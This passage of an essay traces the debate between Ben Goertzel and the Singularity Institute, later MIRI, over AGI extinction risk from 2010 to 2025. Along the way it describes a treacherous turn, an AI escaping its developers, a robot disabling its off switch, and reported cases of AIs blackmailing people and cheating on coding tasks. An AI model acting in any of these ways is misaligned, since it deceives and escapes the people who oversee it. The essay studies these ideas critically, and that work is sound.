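A Less Wrong reader called Szabo's post "a terrible misrepresentation". The reader wrote that the institute's staff had explicitly rejected appeals to tiny probabilities and had argued that the risks were quite probable. Others replied that Yudkowsky had refused to name a probability or a timescale. Refusing to name a number makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether an argument relies on a tiny probability, but it does not mean that the argument does.

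One commenter argued that a probable danger isn't enough to justify a donation, because the institute's work must also be likely to avert it. If the danger is 50% likely and a donation has one chance in a billion of preventing it, the donor is still relying on a tiny probability. Someone replied that many questions about Friendly AI were still unexplored, and that nobody knew enough to rule out progress, as physicists can rule out perpetual motion machines. This is a good reason not to assume that the work is hopeless, but it gives little support for thinking that any particular group will succeed.

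### What a year of delay costs

Goertzel believed that caution would also kill people. He wrote that advanced AGI would "surely" help to cure diseases and vastly extend human life. His answer to the Holocaust comparison was that if you avoid creating beneficial AGI because of speculative concerns, "then you're killing my grandma". (He was partly joking.)

Goertzel's "surely" is also an assertion, and he argued for it no more than his critics had argued for "highly likely". Still, if AGI could save lives, any delay could lead to deaths, and we can estimate how many.

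A reader in the thread, discussing running copies of Yudkowsky's brain, mentioned that 150,000 people die every day. If AGI would have prevented all of these deaths, delaying it by a year would mean about 55 million more deaths. Extinction in 2010 would have killed about 6.9 billion people, and 55 million is about 0.8% of that. A year's delay is therefore worth it if it reduces the chance of extinction by more than 0.8 percentage points, for example from 10% to 9%.

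This calculation assumes that an AGI would end all deaths as soon as it existed, that each death counts equally, and that only people alive now matter. It also assumes that nothing else goes wrong during the year. Changing these assumptions changes the answer:

| Assumption | Reduction in extinction risk that justifies a one-year delay |
|---|---|
| AGI prevents every death | 0.8 percentage points |
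| AGI prevents half of all deaths | 0.4 percentage points |
| AGI gives each person it saves 10 more years, and extinction costs each person 40 | 0.2 percentage points |
| AGI prevents every death and also removes a 0.1% yearly chance of extinction from other causes | 0.9 percentage points |

Goertzel would have stressed the last row, because he suspected that AGI was our best hope of surviving the century's other dangers.

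These thresholds are low for anyone who believed the Scary Idea. Suppose the careful project from the earlier example had no rivals. Its AGI would still have an 80% chance of killing everyone if run today, and each year of checking would halve that chance. The first year would reduce the risk by 40 percentage points and the sixth by 1.25. The seventh would reduce it by only about 0.6, so the project should run its AGI after six years, with a remaining risk of 1.25%. If only people alive now count, even someone who fully accepted the danger should not wait for a proof.

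Bostrom's 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste" changes the result by counting future people. If humanity survives, it might spread far beyond Earth and last for a very long time. Extinction would waste all of that future, and delay only part of it. Suppose AGI would begin a good future that lasts a billion years, with every year equally valuable. A one-year delay then loses a billionth of the total, while reducing the chance of extinction by one percentage point saves an expected hundredth of it, enough to justify a delay of up to ten million years.

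With these numbers, the careful project should keep checking for 29 years instead of six. It still shouldn't wait forever, because if the risk keeps halving, the reduction in the thirtieth year is worth less than the lost year. (Nobody should expect a real project's risk to halve so reliably.)

Readers in the thread disagreed about which people to count. One contrasted the finite loss of "some set of grandmas" with the infinite loss of all the people who would otherwise have lived. Another thought extinction would be a finite loss of 6.8 billion lives. Placing the burden of proof on either side can't settle this, because it is a question of values. Goertzel and a critic could therefore agree on every probability and still disagree about whether to delay.

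The calculation also works only if the delay reduces the overall risk of extinction. If Goertzel's own project stopped for a year and a less careful one finished first, the delay could lead to 55 million deaths and also increase that risk.

### The informed people who disagreed

Goertzel also appealed to authority by naming Hanson, Bostrom and Kurzweil among the well-informed futurists who rejected the Scary Idea. He saw nothing wrong with radical ideas that respected colleagues did not accept, and said that most of his friends in AGI research were less enthusiastic about his approach than he was. But he was not telling whole research fields that they were "bound to kill everybody" if they succeeded.

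It is reasonable to ask for more evidence for such an extreme claim. The reader who donated to the institute made a similar comparison, to someone saying that a particle collider has a 75% chance of destroying the universe. The reader would want to know what independent experts thought, and would expect more than a consistent argument. But physicists have well-tested theories of what happens in a collider, and nobody in 2010 had a comparable theory of superhuman AI, so expert opinion was much weaker evidence about AGI.

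Hanson is the strongest of Goertzel's examples because his reasons are on record. His doubt about a local takeover is evidence against the takeoff premise, but it has little bearing on whether an AGI would have the right values.

Kurzweil was an adviser to the institute, so he presumably knew its views. Goertzel did not quote him or give Kurzweil's reasons for disagreeing, so it is hard to know how much weight Kurzweil's opinion deserves.

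The reader who asked for a reference for Bostrom's position received a link to his paper "Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which warns against assuming that artificial minds would resemble those of humans or other animals. Another participant objected that Goertzel urged caution too. The participants needed to know whether Bostrom thought that projects like Goertzel's would probably end the human race unless someone first developed a theory of Friendly AI. Nobody in the exchange found a statement from Bostrom either way, so Goertzel's claim was unsupported but not refuted.

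Even if Goertzel was right about Bostrom, Bostrom did not necessarily support going ahead. "Astronomical Waste" implies that a 5% chance of extinction would justify an extremely long delay if the delay could remove that risk. Someone could therefore reject the Scary Idea as a prediction and still agree with Goertzel's critics about what to do.

The way Goertzel chose his group also matters. Suppose 20 well-informed futurists studied the institute's arguments, and eight were convinced and began working with it. If Goertzel then excluded those eight as members of the institute's circle, all 12 of the remaining futurists would be dissenters. The institute's supporters had the opposite problem, because people who found the arguments unconvincing had less reason to keep reading Less Wrong. One reader quoted Yudkowsky as telling newcomers that they would soon stop suspecting that their smart friends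 disagreed because of some secret knowledge. Some friends may indeed have no such knowledge, but newcomers could use this as an excuse to ignore all of them.

### Where the burden falls now

The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, released in October 2025, puts the burden of proof on builders. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. This is less demanding than the proof some of Goertzel's critics wanted, since scientists can agree that something is safe without a theorem. It is also close to what Goertzel guessed "provably" meant, since he had suggested that "the overwhelming majority of scientists" might judge a proof's assumptions.

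A month later, in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) put the burden of proof on those who predict extinction. The three had founded Mechanize, an AI company, and like Goertzel they had critics who told them their work would destroy the world. They were replying to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and complained that Yudkowsky and Soares relied on parables and analogies instead of evidence.

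Barnett and colleagues wanted a theory that made testable predictions about the systems that come before superintelligence. They agreed that it would be unreasonable to demand an unfriendly superintelligence as evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares had listed cases of AIs blackmailing people, cheating on coding tasks and encouraging users' delusions, and said that a theory of "alien drives" predicts such behaviour. Barnett and colleagues answered that these behaviours were rare and distinctly human. A commenter on an Effective Altruism Forum repost of the essay thought that this missed the danger, because a single human who became superintelligent might also be disastrous, since that person's preferences could be selfish without being alien.

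The essay compares suspecting friendly AIs of hidden motives to suspecting a colleague who brings cookies to work of wanting to poison everyone. Without specific evidence, the suspicion about the colleague is implausible, partly because we know how millions of other colleagues have behaved, including many who had opportunities to poison people. We have no such record for AIs that could take over the world.

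Good behaviour from today's AIs is evidence against hidden motives only if an AI with hidden motives would behave well less often than one without them. Suppose a friendly AI would pass a certain test 99% of the time, and a hostile one would pass it 80% of the time because it sometimes revealed its motives. Ten independent passes would then multiply the odds that the AI is friendly rather than hostile by about eight. If the hostile AI could also pass 99% of the time, the ten passes would not be evidence either way, and Yudkowsky and Soares would still need some other reason to believe in the hostile motives behind their prediction of disaster.

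Another commenter on the essay argued that it is silly to answer a logical argument about future systems by citing a lack of empirical evidence, since some dangers might appear only in very capable AIs. The commenter also complained that when researchers do demonstrate such behaviour, people dismiss the experiment as artificial. Logical arguments are a kind of evidence, but arguing that a danger might appear in very capable AIs does not show that it will, and the book's title makes the stronger claim that everyone dies.

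Barnett and colleagues are therefore right to ask for more evidence for that title. Their argument is weaker when they question why we should expect a sharp division between AIs too weak to resist correction and AIs strong enough to kill everyone. They expect a long period in between, when AIs would be something like Microsoft, hard to shut down but unable to take over the world. As evidence that developers could use this period well, they point out that language models became much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI released them, noticed problems and fixed them.

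This evidence goes some way towards meeting the burden of proving safety, but all of it comes from systems too weak to defeat the people correcting them. Someone who predicts a sudden jump in ability has to give a reason to expect one, and a company whose safety plan assumes no such jump has to explain why it expects to have enough time.

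## Did the Singularity Institute supply the argument Goertzel asked for?

In the post that IEET republished, Goertzel complained that he had never seen a clear logical argument for the Scary Idea. He asked readers to send him a link if one existed, and promised to revise the post if they did. A Less Wrong reader pointed out that a single link would refute the complaint, and said that if nobody could supply one, writing the argument should be an obvious priority for the institute.

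Goertzel did not insist on a mathematical argument. He later suggested David Chalmers's "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis" (2010) as a model, finding it somewhat dull but precise. The paper argues that a Singularity, a runaway growth in machine intelligence, could plausibly happen within a couple of centuries. Goertzel wanted an equally careful argument about whether it would kill everyone. He said he would stop his work, which included OpenCog, if someone gave him a rational argument that the work would most probably destroy humanity.

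### What readers offered in 2010

Goertzel said his conversations with the institute's supporters nearly always went the same way. A supporter would tell him that a human-level OpenCog would almost surely kill everyone. When he asked why, the supporter would say the argument was complicated but he would understand it if he read Less Wrong. Goertzel would answer that he had read the posts and ask for a systematic version, and the supporter would say that nobody who understood the argument had found time to write one.

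An argument spread over several hundred blog posts can be sound, but a critic has to guess which posts contain the premises, and its defenders can always say he missed one.

The shortest document that readers recommended was Kaj Sotala's two-page conference paper from 2010. It supported the takeoff premise but did not address random minds, fragile value or the dangers of an unproven design.

Alexander Kruel, who posted on Less Wrong as XiXiDu, asked for something more ambitious. On 1 November 2010, three days after Goertzel's post, he listed what he wanted the institute to publish. Earlier that year he had written *Should I believe what the SIAI claims?*, which attracted more than 500 comments, though by January 2011 he thought it was outdated and that he could do much better.

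Readers directed Kruel to the institute's new overview of its ideas, which he had already linked to. He thought it would help people who had never considered the risks of AI, but he wanted a document for people like Goertzel, who knew the available material, still doubted it, and were unsure what the institute wanted them to do. He said it should list the basic assumptions, give a rough way of estimating how likely each was, and compare AGI with other dangers such as climate change. Readers could then enter their own values and follow a set procedure to reach their own estimate.

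Such a procedure could have shown people where they disagreed. Suppose one reader gives a hard takeoff a 0.9 chance and a lethal result after one a 0.5 chance, while another reverses the two numbers. Both get a 0.45 chance of extinction through a hard takeoff, but the first most needs evidence about an AGI's goals, and the second about how fast it would improve. The procedure would not have supplied the missing evidence, since people would still have had to choose the numbers.

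### The institute's papers of 2012

The institute hired Luke Muehlhauser in September 2011, and he soon co-wrote two papers on its basic ideas. He wrote one of them, "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import", with Anna Salamon as the opening chapter of a book. The paper argues that there is a substantial chance people will create human-level AI before 2100. It then argues that, if they do, there is a good chance an intelligence explosion, in which AIs design ever better AIs, will produce vastly superhuman AI. Its third main claim is that an uncontrolled explosion could destroy everything we value, while a controlled one would benefit humanity enormously.

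The second claim supports the takeoff premise and is about as strong as Goertzel's "fairly likely". The third concerns what happens after a takeoff, but "could destroy" is much weaker than "highly likely to destroy". Goertzel mostly agreed with the chapter but found it rather unexciting, calling it "plain vanilla Singularitarianism". He noted that it did not try to argue for the Scary Idea or for the possibility of provably Friendly AI. Muehlhauser agreed that it covered only the basics.

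Muehlhauser wrote the other paper, "The Singularity and Machine Ethics", with Louie Helm. They argued that human values are complex and hard to specify, and gave examples of simple goals that would go badly wrong in a very powerful machine. A machine told to maximise pleasure, for instance, might do so in ways that hardly anyone would want. This supports the premise that human values are complex and fragile, at least for builders who try to write values down. Goertzel agreed that values are hard to write down but hoped to teach them instead, so convincing him also required an argument that teaching would fail.

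Together, the two papers covered more than Sotala's had. But someone could accept everything in them and still think that a carefully raised AGI had a good chance of turning out well.

### Muehlhauser's answer

Muehlhauser took up the missing argument in his email dialogue with Goertzel, which ran from January to May 2012. In January he asked whether Goertzel's October 2010 post still reflected his views, and Goertzel replied in March that it basically did. Goertzel added that Michael Anissimov, a longtime institute staff member, had promised after the post appeared to write a rigorous argument that an AGI built without a theory of Friendliness was almost certain to kill all humans. More than 16 months later, Anissimov had not done so.

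Goertzel also described an exchange with Salamon when she spoke to his class at Rutgers University in 2010. As he remembered it, she told the students that a superhuman AGI would almost surely destroy humanity unless its builders based it carefully on an explicit theory of Friendliness. When he asked why, she replied that a mind picked at random would have effectively no chance of being friendly. He objected that nobody was proposing to build a random mind. She then said that he must at least admit a non-zero risk, and that with such high stakes it was better to be safe than sorry.

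Goertzel described having much the same argument with Anissimov, Yudkowsky, Michael Vassar, Tyler Emerson and another supporter of the institute. His account is one-sided, but it shows that he already knew his best reply to the premise about random minds, which was that it was irrelevant to his project. He left this reply out of his post and said only that he was not convinced random minds would be unfriendly. If he had included it, his critics would have had to explain why a taught mind would be as dangerous as a random one.

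Muehlhauser sympathised with Goertzel. He said publicly that the Scary Idea was commonly held at the institute, but that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it, at least not to his satisfaction. He planned to try to formalise the arguments and then write up the case for whatever he ended up believing, which might be a weaker claim.

Muehlhauser's statement is the best evidence that Goertzel had been right about the state of the literature, because Muehlhauser ran the institute, believed in its mission, and would have gained a great deal by linking to the argument. It does not show that the institute was wrong about AGI, since people can have good reasons they have never written down properly.

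Goertzel suspected that the institute's people would find huge holes in the argument if they tried to state it rigorously, or that they already knew about the holes and were avoiding the attempt. Muehlhauser said he was simply busy running an organisation, and he wished Bostrom and Yudkowsky had written something like Chalmers's paper ten years earlier. *A Scholarly AI Risk Wiki*, a proposal written while the institute still had its old name, supports his explanation. According to the proposal, most research on AI risk had never been written up and existed only in "the brains and Google docs" of people like Yudkowsky and Bostrom.

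### Was Goertzel consistent?

Goertzel called it "almost obvious" that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion could destroy everything we value. One reader was puzzled that he could grant this and still reject the Scary Idea. The reader suggested that Goertzel either was almost certain his own AGI would set off the good kind of explosion, or accepted a significant chance of destroying everything and couldn't see why that would alarm anyone.

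Goertzel could think that an uncontrolled AGI might do great harm and still work on AGI without contradicting himself. But the reader was right to ask why he was confident that he could control it. By 2012 he was also writing an article called "Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable", so he could no longer rely much on doubts about whether an explosion would happen. His case now depended mostly on his belief that a well-raised AGI would turn out well.

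In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), Goertzel said he had a strong intuition that people could make OpenCog into a human-level intelligence, and that it would be benevolent if they raised it properly. He acknowledged that he could fully support by argument only the claim that this seemed plausible. He thought the institute likewise had a strong intuition that AGI would kill everyone, but a rational argument only that it might.

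If both sides were relying on intuition, Goertzel thought his own was enough to justify continuing. In a modern democracy, he wrote, a rough intuition is often enough to start a project, but getting someone else's work banned takes an ironclad argument or a lot of hysteria. This is a fair description of how people start companies, but it works less well as a justification for building AGI. Someone who opens a restaurant on a hunch mainly risks their own money, while Goertzel accepted that AGI might in the worst case wipe out humanity.

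### The Mickey Mouse maximiser

Much of the dialogue concerned an imaginary superintelligence whose goal is to reshape every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse. Muehlhauser expected such a machine to keep its goal, for the reasons Omohundro had given, but Goertzel's intuition was that such a machine could not exist.

Goertzel argued that pursuing explicit goals takes a lot of computation, so a highly intelligent system in the real world would also rely on processes it did not deliberately control. Those processes would interact with the world and might make the system drift from some goals towards others. He expected it to drift away from a goal as stupid as the Mickey Mouse one, which he called "out of sync with the Cosmos". He admitted that this phrase was imprecise and that he had no rigorous argument that the system would drift away from such goals.

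The first part of this reasoning is a serious objection to the idea that an AGI would protect one fixed goal forever, since people's goals change without their ever deciding to change them. The problem is that the new goals may not be better. A man who loses interest in stamps might take up gardening or gambling, and an AGI that lost interest in Mickey Mouse would not necessarily become interested in human welfare.

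Muehlhauser asked what "stupid" meant here. Both men had defined intelligence as something like skill at achieving goals, and by that definition a machine that covered the universe with Mickey Mouse images would be extremely intelligent. Goertzel replied that he used this definition in his daily work but thought it left something out. As an alternative to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, he proposed the "Interdependency Thesis" that in practice an agent's level of intelligence is closely connected with the goals it is likely to have. He asked why anyone should care which combinations of intelligence and goals were possible in principle.

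The Interdependency Thesis could be true without supporting Goertzel's position. For example, highly intelligent minds might nearly always become fascinated by physics and want to use the whole solar system for experiments. Goertzel needed a link between intelligence and goals that leave room for people, and the thesis does not provide one.

Bostrom gave the example of a superintelligence that valued only the digits of pi. Goertzel replied that calculating pi may not require superintelligence, so a superintelligence would be unlikely to keep that goal. One reader objected that people happily devote themselves to pi, proving theorems about it, inventing faster methods, building supercomputers to calculate it and writing books about the work. A simple goal can evidently occupy a clever mind for a long time, though this doesn't show how often a clever mind would have such a goal.

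Another reader gave Goertzel a better defence than his own, arguing that a project with a silly goal would fail to attract money and its makers or the government would shut it down, so more useful machines would overtake it. The same reader was not entirely reassured by this, because people might avoid a universe full of paperclips but get one full of money or extraordinary stock prices. Competition between projects removes goals that nobody would pay for, but plenty of people would pay for a machine that maximised their profits.

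One participant suggested that the two sides kept misunderstanding each other because Less Wrong readers tended to imagine every AGI as a computer program, while Goertzel imagined at least some as rather like people. The Mickey Mouse goal seems bizarre for a person but ordinary for a program. The participant thought Less Wrong readers should have argued that person-like AIs would not be person-like enough, but mostly just assumed it.

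### The nearest thing to an argument

In April 2012 Muehlhauser briefly set out the kind of argument Goertzel had requested. He used the term "optimization power" rather than "intelligence" for an agent's ability to make the world match its preferences. He argued that AGIs with far more optimization power than humans would probably arrive within a century or two. Such an AGI would "almost certainly" pursue something people do not want, he said, because human wishes are complicated and fragile, and people are still unsure what they are.

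Muehlhauser's argument includes the "almost certainly" that the published papers lacked. But he infers failure from complexity too quickly, since machines can learn complicated things, such as how to recognize faces, from examples. He needed to show either that an AGI could not learn to want what people want, or that a small mistake in what it learned would be fatal.

Goertzel mostly objected instead to calling a superhuman mind an optimiser, which he thought was like a dog calling a human an "eating and mating power". People do eat and mate, but this explains very little of what they do. The comparison is a good warning against overconfidence about minds far beyond ours, but it gives humans no reason to feel safe. Such a mind could harm us for reasons we can't understand, just as builders putting up a library can crush an ants' nest.

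They also disagreed about Omohundro's drives. Goertzel thought the argument for them held only if many separate AIs competed for resources, as animals do. A reader replied that the drives follow from having a goal at all. The reader seems right about the basic cases, since Omohundro's chess-playing robot would have a reason to disable its off switch even if no other robot existed. Goertzel had a better objection about how common the drives would be. Bostrom had written that many intelligent agents were likely to pursue certain intermediate aims because those aims help with a "wide range" of goals, and Goertzel complained that a wide range could be any size.

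Suppose builders might give an AGI any of 1,000 goals, and seizing resources would help with 300 of them. That is a wide range, but if all the goals are equally likely, only 30% of AGIs would have this reason to seize resources. If nine out of ten builders choose one of the 300, perhaps because open-ended goals like profit are more useful to them, 90% would. The institute needed an argument about which goals builders would choose, and the phrase "wide range" did not provide one.

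The two men ended their discussion in May because Muehlhauser thought they were no longer getting much out of it. He referred readers to Bostrom's paper.

### Bostrom's *Superintelligence*

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014. He worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, so the book was not strictly a reply from the Singularity Institute, by then renamed MIRI, which Goertzel had criticised. Goertzel thought the difference unimportant. In *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials* (2015), he wrote that Yudkowsky had already expressed every big idea in the book, and that Bostrom had treated those ideas with the rigour of a first-rate analytic philosopher, much as Chalmers had done for the Singularity.

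The book covers all four premises Goertzel listed in 2010. Bostrom argued that almost any goal could accompany great intelligence, which supports the premise about random minds. He supported the fragility premise with "perverse instantiation", in which a machine follows its instructions in a way nobody intended. For example, a machine told to make people smile might paralyse their faces into permanent smiles. He described a fast takeoff lasting minutes, hours or days, which would leave people almost no time to deliberate. He also described a "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates until it is strong enough to strike, which is a reason not to trust a design just because it has behaved well.

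Goertzel answered most of these arguments. He thought perverse instantiation was a problem for machines that maximise an explicit score, and might not affect one that absorbed human values by living with people. He saw no reason to think a treacherous turn especially likely, and suggested that researchers look for the conditions that produce one in AIs below the human level. He also objected to Bostrom's description of a fast takeoff, in which "the game is already lost" before anyone notices. He thought this assumed that the resulting AGI would be bad for people, when it might help them or leave.

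Goertzel's main complaint was the same as in 2010. He said Bostrom implied throughout, but never wrote outright, that an AGI produced by ordinary science and engineering would probably kill everyone. In the chapter "Is the default outcome doom?", Bostrom in effect answered "maybe". Goertzel thought a better title for the chapter's argument would be "Is doom a plausible outcome?", and that Bostrom could have written an equally colourful chapter asking whether the default outcome was utopia.

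If Goertzel read Bostrom's book correctly, it is the most complete defence of the four premises from this period, but it does not go as far as the Scary Idea. Bostrom deserves some credit for this, since he claimed roughly what he could support. A reader who wanted a reason for "highly likely" would have had to supply the probabilities. Goertzel concluded from the lack of numbers that neither Bostrom nor Yudkowsky had a rational basis for estimating them. He gave no numbers either, and said only that the odds of AGI killing everyone were "not that high".

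### What Goertzel conceded in 2015

In the same article, Goertzel divided the view he was criticising into six claims. He tended to agree that superintelligence is possible, that self-improving machines are a likely route to it, and that people would usually be unable to predict what such a machine would do. He also tended to agree that an AGI which started with human-friendly goals and could modify itself freely would probably end up with different ones. He partly agreed that its later goals would probably have little in common with human values. He did not really accept the final claim, that this would quite likely end the human race.

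Goertzel had moved much closer to his critics' position. In 2010 he had called human value fairly robust, but now he thought that an AGI would probably abandon its initial goals. If so, raising it well offers less protection than he had suggested. He still insisted that a mind engineered and taught by humans would not be random, and nor would its descendants, but this is reassuring only if the upbringing has some lasting effect.

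Goertzel argued that minds develop by becoming interested in fundamentally different things, and that a machine that could never do this would not be very intelligent. But his position also required kindness to last through such changes. A child who wants to be an astronaut, for example, usually gives up that ambition but may keep the kindness her parents taught her.

Suppose each major change that an AGI makes to itself has a 2% chance of replacing tolerable goals with lethal ones, and that it never changes back. The chance of lethal goals is then about 10% after five changes and about 64% after 50. A reader of the 2012 dialogue suggested that the drift would eventually stop, because an AI with vague, shifting goals would build a successor with precise, fixed goals to serve its current ones better. In this example, an AGI that did so early would be much safer than one that kept drifting,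 provided that the goals it fixed were still tolerable.

Goertzel expected the opposite. He argued that if AGIs did compete, the winners would be those willing to create successors completely unlike themselves, because a system that insists on preserving its identity or goals has fewer designs to choose from. This is a good objection to the idea that every advanced AI will try to preserve itself. But the winners he described care only about creating the most powerful successor they can, and they would have an obvious use for the energy and materials that people need.

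The remaining step was from an indifferent AGI to human extinction. Goertzel suggested that very advanced AGIs might find somewhere else to go that humans cannot detect. He thought we could no more predict this than ants could predict whether people settling a new continent would destroy their colonies. This supports uncertainty, as he intended, but it is a much less optimistic defence than his 2010 one.

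### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. In the first part, they argue that developers train modern AIs rather than build them piece by piece, that such AIs will end up with preferences nobody intended, and that humans would lose a conflict with a superintelligent one. In the second, they tell a story in which an AI called Sable escapes its developers' control and humanity eventually dies out. In the third, they argue that nobody is close to solving the problem and call for an international agreement to stop development.

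In this book, Yudkowsky finally argued from beginning to end, in a single document, that everyone would die. The book was for the general public and used parables where Goertzel had wanted the style of analytic philosophy, but Goertzel could no longer complain that he had to assemble the argument himself.

The claim had also changed. In 2010 it was that any advanced AGI without a provably safe design would be dangerous. The book's central warning is about a superintelligence built with anything remotely like current techniques and the current understanding of AI. This is easier to defend, because Yudkowsky and Soares can point to specific faults in a specific method and no longer have to show that every possible method short of a proof would fail. The argument also relies much less on the idea of a random mind, since their example of an AI that learns to paint a barn red starts with an AI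 that has done well in training.

The book's argument still depends on a version of the old takeoff premise, that an AI will become too powerful for anyone to correct before its developers have learned how to give it the right preferences. The argument does not require the AI to become superintelligent within hours.

### Goertzel's review

Soon afterwards, Goertzel wrote in *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong* that the book told basically the same story Yudkowsky had been telling for 15 to 20 years, and that his own response was not new either. He accepted that nobody can be certain AGI won't cause extinction, but again objected to the leap from that uncertainty to near-certain doom. He described this objection as the main point of his 2010 post. The table compares his answers over the years.

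| Question | 2010 | 2015 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would a random mind care about humans? | Plausibly not, but he was unconvinced | Human-friendly minds seem to be a small fraction of possible ones | Probably not |
| Does intelligence bring kindness? | Possibly, but he was very unsure | Intelligence and goals are connected in practice | It tends to, as mammals and language models suggest |
| How soon would superhuman AI follow human-level AI? | He could not estimate the odds of a hard takeoff | Probably within years, not decades | He gives no estimate |
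| What would make AGI safer? | Experiments with early systems, then a collective decision | Open development, and perhaps an AGI Nanny | Better designs, good upbringing and decentralised control |

Goertzel's reply about random minds had become much clearer. He now granted that such a mind would probably not care about people, but said that choosing one would be bizarre and difficult. He said real AGIs would be our "mind children", which people would start off with some version of human values and the purpose of serving at least some humans.

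This is a strong reply to what Salamon had told his class 15 years earlier, but it does not answer the book's argument about training. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that developers will try to give AIs good values, and argue that their method will instil something else. Calling an AI a mind child does not show that it will have the values its developers wanted. One reader who liked the review remarked that nobody can be completely sure that a well-raised AGI or human child won't become a psychopath, but that good parenting helps in both cases. But it helps with children partly because they are born with much the same emotional makeup as their parents.

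Goertzel had also grown more confident that intelligence and values go together. He observed that mammals are more intelligent than reptiles and tend to be more compassionate, and that humans extend compassion more widely than most other mammals. The pattern broadly holds, but mammals also nurse their young and often live in groups, and these traits, rather than intelligence, may explain their compassion.

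His evidence from language models is more recent and more doubtful. He wrote that these systems show that intelligence and values aren't orthogonal, and that our ability to influence their behaviour through training suggests that they can learn values. The second point is reasonable. But if training can push the same model towards good or bad behaviour, its abilities don't determine its values, so language models are better evidence that training shapes values than that intelligence makes a system kind. When researchers trained GPT-4o on insecure code, for example, it sometimes recommended that AIs enslave humans, though nobody had made it more or less intelligent.

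Goertzel no longer discussed whether anyone could prove an AGI safe or how likely a hard takeoff was, as he had in 2010. He had once listed a pause as something humanity might choose after studying artificial toddlers, but now he called halting development "next to impossible" and said that the ship had sailed. He also left out his earlier worry that malicious people might use early AGIs for massive destruction, which matters because he was recommending open-source development. In 2015 he had acknowledged that someone could copy OpenCog's code and use it to develop killer robots.

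He emphasised the danger of concentrated power instead. He argued that AGI is less likely to have narrow, destructive goals if thousands or millions of people help to build and govern it, and he compared this with open-source software, which is often safer than closed software. The comparison works for faults that many readers can find and repair, but less well if one person with a copy can do irreversible harm, because the other contributors then have to stop that person every time.

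Goertzel also worried about the years between early AGI and superintelligence. If automation destroyed jobs faster than new ones appeared, and poorer countries could not afford a basic income, he expected terrorism and authoritarian crackdowns, and he feared that early AGIs would grow up in that environment. He accused his opponents of distracting people from such problems. But these fears partly support their case, because a world in that condition would be a bad place to raise an AGI carefully.

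Goertzel had accused Yudkowsky and Soares of treating beneficial AGI as impossible. One reader corrected him, noting that their claim covers only AI built with something like current technology. Goertzel does not use that technology for his own main project, Hyperon, which his team is building very differently from language models. He thinks language models lack the structure needed for human-level AGI and will not reach it by getting bigger.

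The two sides, then, need not contradict each other about language models. Yudkowsky and Soares could be right that a superintelligence grown from today's models would be lethal, and Goertzel could be right to expect that nobody will ever grow one. But the book's warning also covers anything that relies on our present understanding of AI, so for Hyperon, Goertzel would have to explain why his understanding is good enough. His answer was that designing AGIs for self-reflection and moral agency doesn't guarantee safety but makes a good outcome more likely. He could say this without knowing whether such a design raises the chance from 5% to 10% or from 90% to 95%.

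### What changed for Yudkowsky

Goertzel regards Yudkowsky as the inconsistent one. He recalls that Yudkowsky visited his company Webmind in New York in 2000 to persuade its staff to stop building AGI, or at least to think very hard about safety. On the same visit, Goertzel says, Yudkowsky showed him Flare, a programming language he was developing to build AGI himself. In Goertzel's view, Yudkowsky has alternated ever since between saying that only he can build a safe AGI and saying that anyone who builds one will kill everyone.

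These are an opponent's recollections, but some of the history is on record. In an essay first written in 1996, which Goertzel quotes, Yudkowsky calculated that the Singularity would arrive in 2021 and added that he would like to do it sooner. He later disowned parts of the essay. When he led the founding of the institute in 2000, its supporters seemed to expect him to solve Friendly AI himself, perhaps any day. According to Goertzel, Yudkowsky then became increasingly impressed by how hard it was to define "friendly" and to keep an AGI friendly as it rewrote itself.

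The two positions that Goertzel contrasts are compatible. Someone can believe that every AGI will be lethal until a particular problem is solved, and also hope to solve it. As Yudkowsky's hope of a quick solution faded, the same belief led him to a different recommendation. In 2000 he asked one company in New York to slow down while he worked on a safe design. In 2025 he wanted every country to stop, and he no longer made an exception for himself.
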